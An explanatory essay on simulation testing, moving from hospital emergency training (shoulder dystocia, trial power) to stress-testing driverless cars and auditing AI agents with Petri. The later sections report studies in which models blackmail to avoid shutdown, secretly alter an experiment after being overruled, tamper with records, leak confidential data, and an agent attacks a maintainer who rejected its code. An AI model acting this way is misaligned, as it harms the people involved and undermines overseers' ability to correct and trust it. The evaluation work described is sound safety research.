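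Both studies compare group averages, but a pass mark is supposed to predict how an individual will perform, which is harder to check. In the first half of 2008, the 78 Northwestern residents led the response to 47 cardiac arrests, or about 0.6 each, which was too few for Didwania and colleagues to compare individual residents over time. Testing whether the residents who score best in the simulator also lead the best real resuscitations would require several arrests per resident, for the same reason that an examination needs more than one scenario.

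It can also be less clear whether skills carry over to real patients. Zanin and colleagues include a trial in which 56 paediatric residents in New York practised lumbar puncture, the insertion of a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. The needle drew blood in 25 per cent of real procedures in the trained group and 43 per cent in the comparison group, but in a trial this small, that difference could be due to chance.

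### Shoulder dystocia in Bristol

The best-known evidence that simulation prevents injuries comes from Southmead Hospital in Bristol. In 2000, the hospital introduced a one-day course in which midwives, doctors and other maternity staff rehearse emergencies together. The course, which became known as PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training), includes 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia.

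In *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2015), Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues compared three four-year periods. The table combines their counts of injuries to the nerves of the baby's arm with birth numbers from Papageorgiou and colleagues.

| | 1996–99 (before training) | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 15,908 | 13,117 | 17,073 |
| Recorded shoulder dystocia | 324 (2.0%) | 262 (2.0%) | 562 (3.3%) |
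| Babies with a nerve injury | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| Injuries per recorded case | 7.4% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Injuries per birth | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

Injuries per recorded case fell by 83 per cent between the first period and the last. That figure overstates the improvement, because staff recorded dystocia much more often in the last period. Training may have taught them to recognise mild cases that they would once have considered slightly slow births. Adding mild cases lowers the injury rate per case even if the same number of babies are hurt.

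Counting injuries per birth avoids this problem and still shows a 73 per cent fall. At the old rate, the hospital would have had about 26 injuries in 2009–12, but it had seven. Between the second and third periods, injuries per case fell by almost half while injuries per birth hardly changed, so nearly all of the benefit came within a few years of the first course. Later training may have mainly preserved it.

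Papageorgiou and colleagues give higher injury counts for the same periods, with 39 before training and eight in the last period. Those counts would make the fall in injuries per birth larger, at about 81 per cent.

None of the injuries in the 17,073 births in 2009–12 lasted more than 12 months. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the true rate of lasting injury could still be as high as one in 5,700 births.

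Staff also used recognised manoeuvres more often. They used at least one in 46 per cent of recorded cases before training, 92 per cent in 2001–04 and 99.8 per cent in 2009–12. Better note-keeping could account for some of the rise, since the researchers worked from staff notes. Still, the course teaches these manoeuvres, and they could plausibly prevent the injury.

Other hospitals have had similar results. *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011) reports that these injuries fell from 0.40 to 0.14 per cent of vaginal births. Injuries per case of dystocia fell by almost the same proportion, so a change in recording cannot explain the improvement.

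*Impact of simulation training on the management of shoulder dystocia* covers 113,085 births in Helsinki between 2010 and 2019. Permanent injuries fell from 0.04 to 0.02 per cent of births after training began in 2015, even though risk factors such as diabetes in pregnancy became more common. The number of recorded dystocia cases is a poor denominator for injury rates, because staff can miss cases. Before training, the Helsinki staff recorded dystocia in 0.01 per cent of births, a smaller share than the 0.04 per cent that ended in permanent injury. Unless the 0.01 figure is a misprint, they were missing most cases.

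These are all before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could have affected the results. A hospital that invests in training may also hire more senior staff, change its equipment or offer more caesareans to women with large babies. Hospitals whose injury rates fall are also more likely to publish. The Health Foundation, a British charity that funds research on health care, suggests that training may not fully explain Southmead's results, and that the unit's organisation and culture may matter too. If so, another hospital could buy the course without getting the same benefit.

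### Trials across whole health services

A trial in Scotland tested whether the Bristol results would hold there too. *THISTLE* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2017), the plan for the trial, describes 12 maternity units that had not used PROMPT before. Several Bristol researchers helped to run the trial. The trial team thought it unethical to refuse training to some units, so they used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every unit eventually receives the training, in random order. Four units were to start in each of three steps, six months apart. Researchers could then compare trained and untrained units during the same months, which a before-and-after study cannot do.

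Each unit sent two midwives, an obstetrician and an anaesthetist on a two-day course. The four then returned to teach their colleagues, aiming to train everyone within a year.

The researchers measured babies' *Apgar scores*. Staff score a newborn from 0 to 10 on its colour, pulse, reflexes, movement and breathing. Babies who score below 7 at five minutes have a considerably higher rate of cerebral palsy later. In Bristol, the share of babies with such scores fell from 0.87 to 0.45 per cent after training.

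The Scottish units did not see the same improvement. Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (2019), counted 87,204 births, 1,291 of them with a low score. The rate rose from 1.32 per cent before training to 1.59 per cent after it. But low scores seem to have been getting more common over time, and the births after training took place later on average, so the raw rates partly reflect that trend.

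The researchers therefore adjusted for time and calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a low score with and without training. A ratio of 1 means no difference. They did this in two ways:

- Treating every unit as if it had followed its assigned schedule, the ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.01.
- Using the date on which each unit really started, the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.22.

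The first analysis preserves the randomisation but counts some births in the wrong group, because some units started early or late and two never started. If training worked, correcting the start dates should have made its benefit look larger, but the benefit disappeared. This is a reason to suspect that the 0.79 was partly luck, though the units that started early may also have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit.

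Both intervals rule out a halving of low scores, so the Bristol improvement was not repeated in Scotland, though a smaller benefit remains possible. The University of Aberdeen, which helped run the trial, lists a five-year follow-up as ongoing.

In the Dutch TOSTI trial, Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues randomised whole obstetric units to a one-day course or no course (*Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*). Twelve hospitals sent 471 people in 74 teams to a simulation centre, and another 12 hospitals had no training (Noldus, *Simulation-based team training in obstetrics*).

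Papageorgiou and colleagues report mixed results. The odds of injury to babies from shoulder dystocia halved (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99). But more women in the trained hospitals were treated for heavy bleeding after birth with a transfusion of over four units of blood, or an operation to block blood vessels or remove the womb. The researchers argued that the course had encouraged staff to treat bleeding more actively, and they left severe bleeding out of the combined outcome for judging cost-effectiveness. They may be right, since prompt treatment can save a life. But losing the womb is a serious harm, and a hospital cannot tell whether the change was good without knowing whether more aggressive treatment prevented deaths.

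The finding on shoulder dystocia barely reaches statistical significance and concerns only one of several outcomes. It matters mainly because it comes from a randomised trial and agrees with the results from Bristol and Helsinki. Together, these results make it likely that practising the manoeuvres prevents injuries.

New Zealand's NetworkZ programme ran similar simulation training for surgery in the operating theatres of public hospitals. Health districts joined in four groups, a year apart. Nineteen of the country's 20 districts took part, but only 41 per cent of the estimated 3,800 eligible staff attended. The researchers counted how many of the 90 days after an operation each patient spent alive and out of hospital. Over 436,785 operations, this number rose by 0.12 days, or about three hours, but the researchers could not separate the effect of training from other changes over time, including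 the COVID-19 pandemic.

NetworkZ also shows that different levels of evidence can give different results. Staff rated their teamwork between 0.35 and 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale after the programme, but observers who watched teams go through the surgical safety checklist saw no important change.

### What the reviews conclude

In 2019, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published Merriel and colleagues' review of interactive emergency training. It covered 11 randomised trials with about 2,000 staff and more than 300,000 patients. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues' summary, the reviewers concluded that training may make little or no difference to survival, and rated this evidence as low-certainty. They were even less sure about its effects on complications and staff behaviour. They also found no consistent sign that training worked better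 in the staff's own hospital than in a simulation centre, or when a larger share of staff took part. Evidence Aid's *Interactive training of healthcare providers for managing life‐threatening emergencies in hospital* (2020) describes the effects as uncertain.

A later Cochrane review, by Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, covered only obstetric teams and was somewhat more positive. It concluded that simulation may improve teamwork and might improve some outcomes for mothers and babies, but that high-certainty evidence is lacking.

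Papageorgiou and colleagues are much more confident. In their 2025 review of PROMPT, they found that 37 of 42 studies reported improvements, and they conclude that the course reduces harm if hospitals use the authentic materials, train different professions together and repeat the training every year. But in that count, a small study of mannequin deliveries has the same weight as a trial with 87,204 births, and many of the studies come from the hospital that invented the course.

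The reviewers also cite their own hospital, Hannover Medical School in Germany, where nerve injuries fell from seven in 48 cases of shoulder dystocia before training to one in 23 after it. Recorded dystocia nearly doubled over the same time, from 0.27 to 0.50 per cent of births, so injuries per birth fell less, from about 0.04 to 0.02 per cent. With only one injury after training, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

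Papageorgiou and colleagues list the Scottish trial under "worsened outcomes", apparently because the raw rate of low Apgar scores rose. This is a misreading, since neither adjusted analysis found any deterioration and the Scottish researchers concluded that training as implemented had no effect. Zanin and colleagues describe the same trial as finding a moderate, non-significant reduction, which is accurate for the analysis by schedule but omits the analysis by actual start date.

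Their own review covers 16 studies of intensive care for children and newborns, defined broadly enough to include some maternity training. Only the Scottish trial, the lumbar puncture trial and a trial in Mexico were randomised. The Mexican trial covered 50,589 births and found a 40 per cent reduction in newborn deaths eight months after low-cost emergency training. Ten of the 13 non-randomised studies reported better outcomes of care. Weaker designs may exaggerate the benefit, which would explain the difference between the two groups, but three trials are too few to establish this.

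Weaker designs are also common elsewhere. *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes*, the report of a South African trial, counts 101 studies in nine earlier reviews. About half were before-and-after or time-series studies, and 13 were randomised trials.

The most favourable headline figure comes from Raeymaekers, Balant and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Simulation-Based Training on Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes in Delivery Rooms*. They added up the patients from seven studies and found that harmful outcomes fell from 6.9 to 3.8 per cent after training. The harmful outcomes were of two kinds:

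| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mother needed a blood transfusion | 645 of 20,067 (3.2%) | 644 of 20,078 (3.2%) |
| Baby had a low Apgar score | 5,760 of 72,246 (8.0%) | 1,296 of 31,022 (4.2%) |
| Both combined | 6,405 of 92,313 (6.9%) | 1,940 of 51,100 (3.8%) |

Transfusions did not fall. They were also the less common outcome, and their share of the records rose from 22 per cent before training to 39 per cent afterwards. That shift alone would have lowered the combined rate from 6.9 to 6.1 per cent, even if training had prevented nothing.

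The same problem may affect the Apgar scores. One of the studies covered premature babies, who have low scores far more often than babies born at term. If that study supplied a larger share of the births before training than after, the pooled rate of low scores would fall even if no baby did better. Comparing the rates before and after training within each study, then combining the results, would avoid this. Raeymaekers and colleagues acknowledge that the studies differ and that some deliveries are counted twice, but they still describe the evidence as robust, which their table does not support.

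### Why the Scottish trial may have missed a benefit

The simplest explanation is that many Scottish staff did not receive the training that Bristol's staff had. Some units left out the sessions on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several left out shoulder dystocia. The researchers could not measure what share of staff each unit had trained, but they doubted that units had reached the 90 to 95 per cent achieved by earlier successful programmes. McGowan and colleagues (2023) describe the effects of large health care improvement programmes as variable and often disappointing.

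A similar programme in the Australian state of Victoria trained only about half of the staff. Across 43,408 births, fewer babies had low Apgar scores at one minute, but the share with low scores at five minutes did not change. Wales later provided a national team to help its maternity units run PROMPT, and between 82.5 and 100 per cent of maternity staff attended in the first 15 months. A small country can therefore train most of its maternity staff, but attendance does not show that babies benefit.

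If researchers blame poor implementation whenever outcomes fail to improve, no result could count against the course. A health service also has to base its decision on what its hospitals will actually do, and the Scottish trial is good evidence about that. Results in the trial did not improve the longer a unit had been training, even after two years. Some improvement might be expected if units had merely been slow to train everyone.

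Another possibility is that the outcome was too broad. A baby can have a low Apgar score because of an infection that began before labour, which no drill for shoulder dystocia would prevent. These effects multiply. If a course prevents half of the low scores that arise in the emergencies it covers, those emergencies account for 40 per cent of all low scores, and half of the staff attend, the overall reduction is roughly

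0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

The 40 per cent is only an illustration, but the example shows how a course that works well could have a small effect on the total. But Bristol's Apgar scores improved by almost half on the same broad measure, so the breadth of the measure cannot explain the difference between Bristol and Scotland unless something besides the drills was also improving care in Bristol.

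### How many patients a trial needs

Even a real benefit can be too small for a trial to detect. A trial's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when training really works. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two equal groups of patients with outcome rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

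The 7.85 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and 80 per cent power. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a benefit half as large requires about four times as many patients.

The Scottish researchers planned to detect a fall in low Apgar scores from 1.18 to 0.77 per cent. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0118 × 0.9882 + 0.0077 × 0.9923) / 0.0041² ≈ 9,000.

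| Benefit to detect | Rate without training | Rate with training | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% fewer low Apgar scores | 1.18% | 0.77% | 9,000 births |
| 10% fewer low Apgar scores | 1.18% | 1.062% | 125,000 births |
| Half as many nerve injuries, starting from Bristol's old rate | 0.15% | 0.075% | 31,400 births |
| Half as many deaths from malignant hyperthermia | 10% | 5% | 432 patients |

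These numbers are minimums, because the formula assumes that patients are randomised individually. Training is given to a whole unit at once, and babies born in the same unit share staff and local conditions, so each extra birth there adds less information. The Scottish researchers calculated that their design, with about 86,000 births, would have 80 per cent power only for a reduction of 35 per cent or more. The formula gives 18,000 births for a 35 per cent reduction at the same power.

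If training in Scotland really lowered the odds of a low score by 21 per cent, as the analysis by schedule suggested, the width of that confidence interval suggests the trial had only about an even chance of producing a significant result. It would have had little chance of detecting a 10 per cent reduction, as in the example of diluted training. Scotland has just over 50,000 births a year, so reaching even the formula's minimum of 250,000 would take nearly five years.

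At the Mayo Clinic's rate of one malignant hyperthermia case in 98,000 anaesthetics, finding 432 patients for each of two groups would take about 85 million anaesthetics, or as many as the whole UK gives in 31 years. No hospital will learn from its own death rate whether its malignant hyperthermia drills work. All nine of the Mayo Clinic's patients survived, so better training could not have lowered its death rate.

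Even cardiac arrests are too rare for one hospital to measure survival well. The Northwestern researchers found no difference in survival between their groups. To detect a rise in survival from 20 to 25 per cent, a study would need about 1,100 arrests per group. These residents led the response to 47 arrests in six months, so Northwestern would need about 23 years to collect enough for both groups. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* reports on children whose hearts had stopped, 13 before a training programme and 19 after. Teams started resuscitation sooner after the programme, but one more death in either group would lower that group's survival rate by five to eight percentage points.

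### Using behaviour as the measure

Detecting a change in staff behaviour takes far fewer patients than detecting a change in survival. To compare average scores, the number needed per group is about 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)². In the 2004 Northwestern comparison, the standard deviation was 20 points and the difference was 24, so 11 arrests per group would have been enough. A programme can therefore check within months whether trained staff act differently in real arrests, though it may never know from its own patients whether the training improves survival.

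The behaviour measured has to be one that affects patients. A drill might lead staff to say each other's names more often without making anyone safer. How quickly staff give dantrolene in malignant hyperthermia is a better measure, because delay is dangerous. For shoulder dystocia, the useful measures are which manoeuvres staff used and how hard they pulled on the baby.

A hospital can check its training by starting it in different departments at different times, preferably in random order, and recording how many staff have attended in each. It should also calculate outcome rates out of all births or operations, since training can change how often staff record an emergency. For very rare events, several hospitals will have to pool their records.

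The evidence for malignant hyperthermia drills is indirect. People who have practised a simulated case handle the next simulated case better, and patients who receive dantrolene sooner have fewer complications. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the time teams save in drills carries over to real operations. Hospitals could start to find out by recording the times of the first sign, the call for help and the first dose in every real case, along with when each team member last practised.

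## Finding rare failures of AI systems in simulated environments

A hospital would have to wait decades for enough real cases of malignant hyperthermia to judge whether its drills work. Developers of AI systems also see few real emergencies, but they can run a simulated one thousands of times without hiring actors or booking a room, so their main problem is choosing what to simulate.

Testers can obtain rare situations in three main ways. They can rebuild past accidents, work through a catalogue of scenarios with many variations of each, or use *adversarial search*, in which people or software search for situations where the system fails. Driverless cars are a good example of all three, because engineers can describe traffic in numbers and a crash is an obvious failure.

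### Rebuilding real crashes

To rebuild a crash, engineers work out how each vehicle moved, then put the AI system in the place of one of the drivers. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The simulator loads the path of the other vehicle in the crash. The driverless car sets off along its own planned route, recording its motion and what its sensors detect.
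2. Once the car reaches a preset state, the simulation runs forward through the critical seconds while the other vehicle keeps to its predetermined path.
3. The software works out how close the two vehicles came to colliding. A minimum time to collision of zero is a crash, and anything above 2.0 counts as free of risk.

This is a *counterfactual simulation*, because it estimates what would have happened with a different driver. Its weakness is that the other vehicle cannot react. A real driver might have braked when the driverless car slowed down, or might have been looking at a phone and not braked.

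Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, used the same approach to study moments when a human safety driver had taken control of a test car. Engineers simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that such a simulation can predict only what could have happened, so some of the simulated collisions might never have occurred. One possible improvement is to run each case with a range of human reactions and give each outcome a probability.

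Crash records also come mostly from human drivers, so they rarely include situations that people handle easily but a machine does not. Engineers who only recreate recorded crashes will miss these situations.

### Varying a catalogue of scenarios

A database of test scenarios can include situations that never ended in a crash. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a database of situations in which another road user causes a conflict and the Waymo car has to respond. When a test car meets a conflict on the road, engineers check whether the database already includes it. They add a set of scenarios to represent it if it is missing, and may add the real example or further variations if it is already there. They also compared the database with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, which Scanlon and colleagues had reconstructed for a separate study in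 2021.

The number of possible versions of a scenario grows quickly as engineers vary more of its features. If a pedestrian is crossing the road and engineers try five walking speeds, five starting distances and four kinds of weather, there are 100 versions. With ten features and five values for each, there are almost ten million. Engineers therefore have to choose which versions to run, and may leave out one in which the system fails.

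AI models can now do some of the work of building simulated scenes. *CrashAgent* (2025) describes a system that turns the text and diagram of a crash report into a simulated scene. Its examples include a crash in which a vehicle hit a deer and a collision at a multi-lane intersection. The system can also add road users to create dangerous situations that were not in the records, or change one driver's behaviour so that the crash does not happen.

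Other simulators learn how road users move by training on recordings instead of using hand-written rules. This makes ordinary traffic more lifelike, but the recordings contain the fewest examples of the events that engineers most want to test. A simulated rare scene can look convincing and still show a frightened driver steering unrealistically. The researchers judged the CrashAgent examples by how well they resembled the original reports, which is weak evidence that the invented scenes are realistic.

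### Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

*Adaptive stress testing* is a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, where the failures were near misses in mid-air. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), researchers applied it to a car with imperfect sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search goes roughly as follows:

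1. Engineers define the failure, such as the car hitting the pedestrian, and reset the simulator to a starting position.
2. At each time step, a search program chooses what happens around the car, such as how the pedestrian moves and how badly the sensors misread the scene. The car responds with its usual software.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that step and whether the failure has occurred.
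4. The program earns a better score for reaching a failure through likely steps, and uses the scores to choose its next attempt.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E.

Here *s* is the state of the simulated world at each step, *a* is the action the search program chose, and *E* is the set of states that count as failures.

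Suppose the program finds two ways to make the car hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian sprints into the road from a standstill, which has a probability of one in a million. In the other, the pedestrian hesitates (1 in 20) and the sensors misjudge the position twice (1 in 50 each time). The combined probability is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50, or one in 50,000. The program will select the second failure because it is 20 times more likely. That failure is probably also more useful to the engineers, because they can improve the sensors but cannot stop people from sprinting.

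The program only needs to run the car's software, so a tester can use the method without access to the software's internal design. A variant looks for situations in which one version of a system fails and another does not. This is helpful after an update, when the old version's record may no longer apply.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. To address this, they built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider variety of failures.

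Engineers can also sort crashes into avoidable and unavoidable ones afterwards. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) proposes rerunning the simulation from just before a crash with a modified version of the software that plans the car's route. If the modified version avoids the crash, a better design could too. The method restarts this late because restarting earlier could produce a completely different journey. But good drivers often avoid crashes by slowing down well in advance. A crash that looks unavoidable one second beforehand might have been easy to prevent ten seconds earlier, just as a patient may be hard to save by the time an anaesthetist calls for help.

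### What a search can prove

A failure found by a search proves that the system can fail in the simulated situation. If that situation could also arise in reality, and the simulator is accurate about the things that affect the failure, engineers have found a real fault. One example is enough, and they can check it by repeating it on a test track.

Engineers cannot work out a system's failure rate from its most likely path to a crash alone. Suppose that path has a probability of one in a million. If there are also 10,000 other paths, each half as likely, the total probability of a crash is about 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. Engineers who took one in a million as the total risk would greatly underestimate it, even if the search had identified the most likely path correctly.

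A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. If engineers had drawn 3,000 situations at random from realistic driving and seen no crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the crash rate. The rule does not apply to a search program, because it chooses its situations deliberately, and all 3,000 may have come from a small, harmless part of the simulation. To get a failure rate from a search, engineers need assumptions about how thoroughly it covered the possible situations and how often each one occurs. Estimating small failure probabilities requires methods designed for that purpose.

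Even a thorough search covers only what the simulator can vary and what the engineers have defined as a failure.

### The Waymo freeway suspension

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones while in public service. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published Waymo's account of the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Potter covers the November incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

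| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
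| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

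Waymo said the May incidents happened because its cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it detected a possible construction zone. The recall report does not describe any simulated tests of the update. Neither Potter nor KQED reports whether Waymo had simulated a closure like the one near Burlingame, so it is unclear whether Waymo had never simulated one or the cars had handled one in simulation and then failed on the road.

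The definition of failure could also have mattered. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. A search for collisions alone would have counted all three drives as successes, even though the cars were in a place where people might have been working. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company also uses simulated deployments to check whether cars complete their trips and obey the rules of the road. Such a check could catch a car in a closed lane if the simulation included the closure.

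The same document argues that neither simulation nor real driving can show on its own that a system is ready. The freeway incidents support this. Construction closures are a foreseeable hazard, yet the cars mishandled them again after two rounds of corrections. The incidents also clustered, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May, as might be expected when many cars run the same software.

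### Simulated workplaces

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, increasingly work as agents that can send emails, edit files and run programs. Researchers test them in simulated workplaces, where the tools are imitations and a script or another AI model plays the colleagues. The failures they look for are usually choices the agent should not make, so the simulation has to give it a realistic chance to make them.

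In the best-known experiments of this kind, from 2025, researchers gave models from several companies jobs in fictional organisations, and some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, that other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

Building a simulated workplace by hand is slow. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, researchers want to know whether a model would use blackmail to protect its goals. They give it the role of Alex, an agent that oversees email at the fictional company Summit Bridge. They then have to create the tools, emails and opportunities for misconduct, run each model, read the transcripts and add up the results.

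Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives most of this work to other AI models:

1. A researcher describes the situation to test in ordinary language.
2. An *auditor* model plans the test and sets up the job. It plays the users and invents what the tools return when the *target*, the model under test, uses them.
3. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach from the same point.
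4. A *judge* model scores the finished transcript for behaviour such as deception, so that researchers can read the most worrying ones first.

Unlike a fixed script, the auditor can respond to actions that nobody planned for, much as the University of Florida's mathematical model of the body could respond to unexpected treatments. But an auditor that invents the contents of a file may contradict itself later, and two runs of the same test may turn out quite differently.

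Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 situations. The second version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), had 181. For the third, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, so that outsiders would regard the results as neutral. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, this gives the target its real instructions and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

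### What the searches found

Lynch and colleagues used Petri to look for new failures in models from six companies. They thought up scenarios, ran them, read the transcripts and kept revising the scenarios that produced interesting behaviour. They then ran three of the finished scenarios 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models, and a judge model classified the results.

| Scenario | What counted as a failure | Highest rates | Other models |
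|---|---|---|---|
| An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and has been overruled | Secretly altering the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20. Ten models had none |
| A company founder asks an agent to hide a suspicious payment to himself | Tampering with company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20. Grok 4.3, 19 of 20 | Two models had none. The other nine ranged from 1 to 17 of 20 |
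| An agent finds evidence that its company is publishing a misleading safety claim | Sending confidential information outside without permission | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models had 1 of 20 each. Six had none |

GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways in the fraud scenario. It tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs, but in one transcript it instead leaked information from the founder's laptop to warn investors, after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues considered refusal the right response, because an agent that acts on its own suspicions could be mistaken.

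In the experiment scenario, many models paused the work or changed files without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and never hid what it had done. A team can reverse an open intervention much more easily than a hidden one, so counting the two as the same failure would obscure an important difference.

Even in these scenarios, 20 runs is a small sample, because a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent in the same scenario.

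AI judges can also introduce errors. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which a model had clearly refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had complied. When the prompt stated that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time. When the consequences were reversed, it was wrong 17 per cent of the time.

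A stricter definition of compliance cut the first figure to 7 per cent, mainly because the model then declined to give a label in most cases. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11 per cent of the time under the original prompt, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are particularly likely to defend. A programme that uses AI judges should therefore have people check a sample of the labelled transcripts, including some that the judge labelled harmless.

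### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Critics can reasonably object that these scenarios are contrived. The researchers write a dramatic situation, give the agent unusual powers and revise the details until something goes wrong. An agent in an ordinary office might never face anything similar.

One of Anthropic's findings supports the objection. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing by their employer, some tried to do so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. However, removing what the researchers called "Chekhov's Gun", after the prop in a play that is bound to matter later, changed the results less than any of their other alterations, including changes to how much freedom the instructions gave the agent.

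At least one similar failure has happened outside a test. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The incident shows that an agent can act against a person who obstructs it even when no researcher has set up the situation, though it does not make every invented scenario plausible.

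The objection casts much more doubt on the failure rates than on whether the failures exist. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by testing it on two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model's high rate may partly reflect how long they spent looking for its weaknesses. A model with a low rate may have a different weakness that nobody looked for. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Anthropic similarly treats Petri's scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on a largely arbitrary choice of situations.

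Making scenarios more realistic can make the results harder to interpret. When Anthropic made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious and surrounded them with routine material, some models took fewer drastic actions. Judging from the transcripts, these models had often missed or ignored the opportunity. A good score is then weak evidence of what a model would have done if it had noticed, just as a simulation can't test a resident's response to a stiff leg if the actor playing the surgeon forgets to mention it.

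### Medical AI in scripted emergencies

Researchers have also tested medical AI systems on emergencies written by doctors. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for a total of 960 responses.

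ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers beforehand. In the main set of emergencies, the tool recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours to see a doctor in 33 of 64 responses, or 52 per cent. The rate differed greatly between cases:

| Emergency | Responses that were not urgent enough |
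|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Severe asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. In the asthma case, the tool labelled the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide an early sign of poor breathing, then treated his ability to still speak in full sentences as reassuring.

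The 52 per cent figure comes from only two illnesses. If the four textbook emergencies are included, the rate falls to 33 of 192, or 17 per cent. The failure rate with real patients would depend on how often each emergency occurs and how people describe it, so neither figure measures it. The difference between the cases is more informative than either rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the tool recognised classic emergencies but failed when the danger lay in how the patient's condition was likely to develop.

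Varying the cases also uncovered a failure that few people would have thought to test for. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and the case included no test results, the tool displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger, the tool displayed the helpline in none of the 16 responses.

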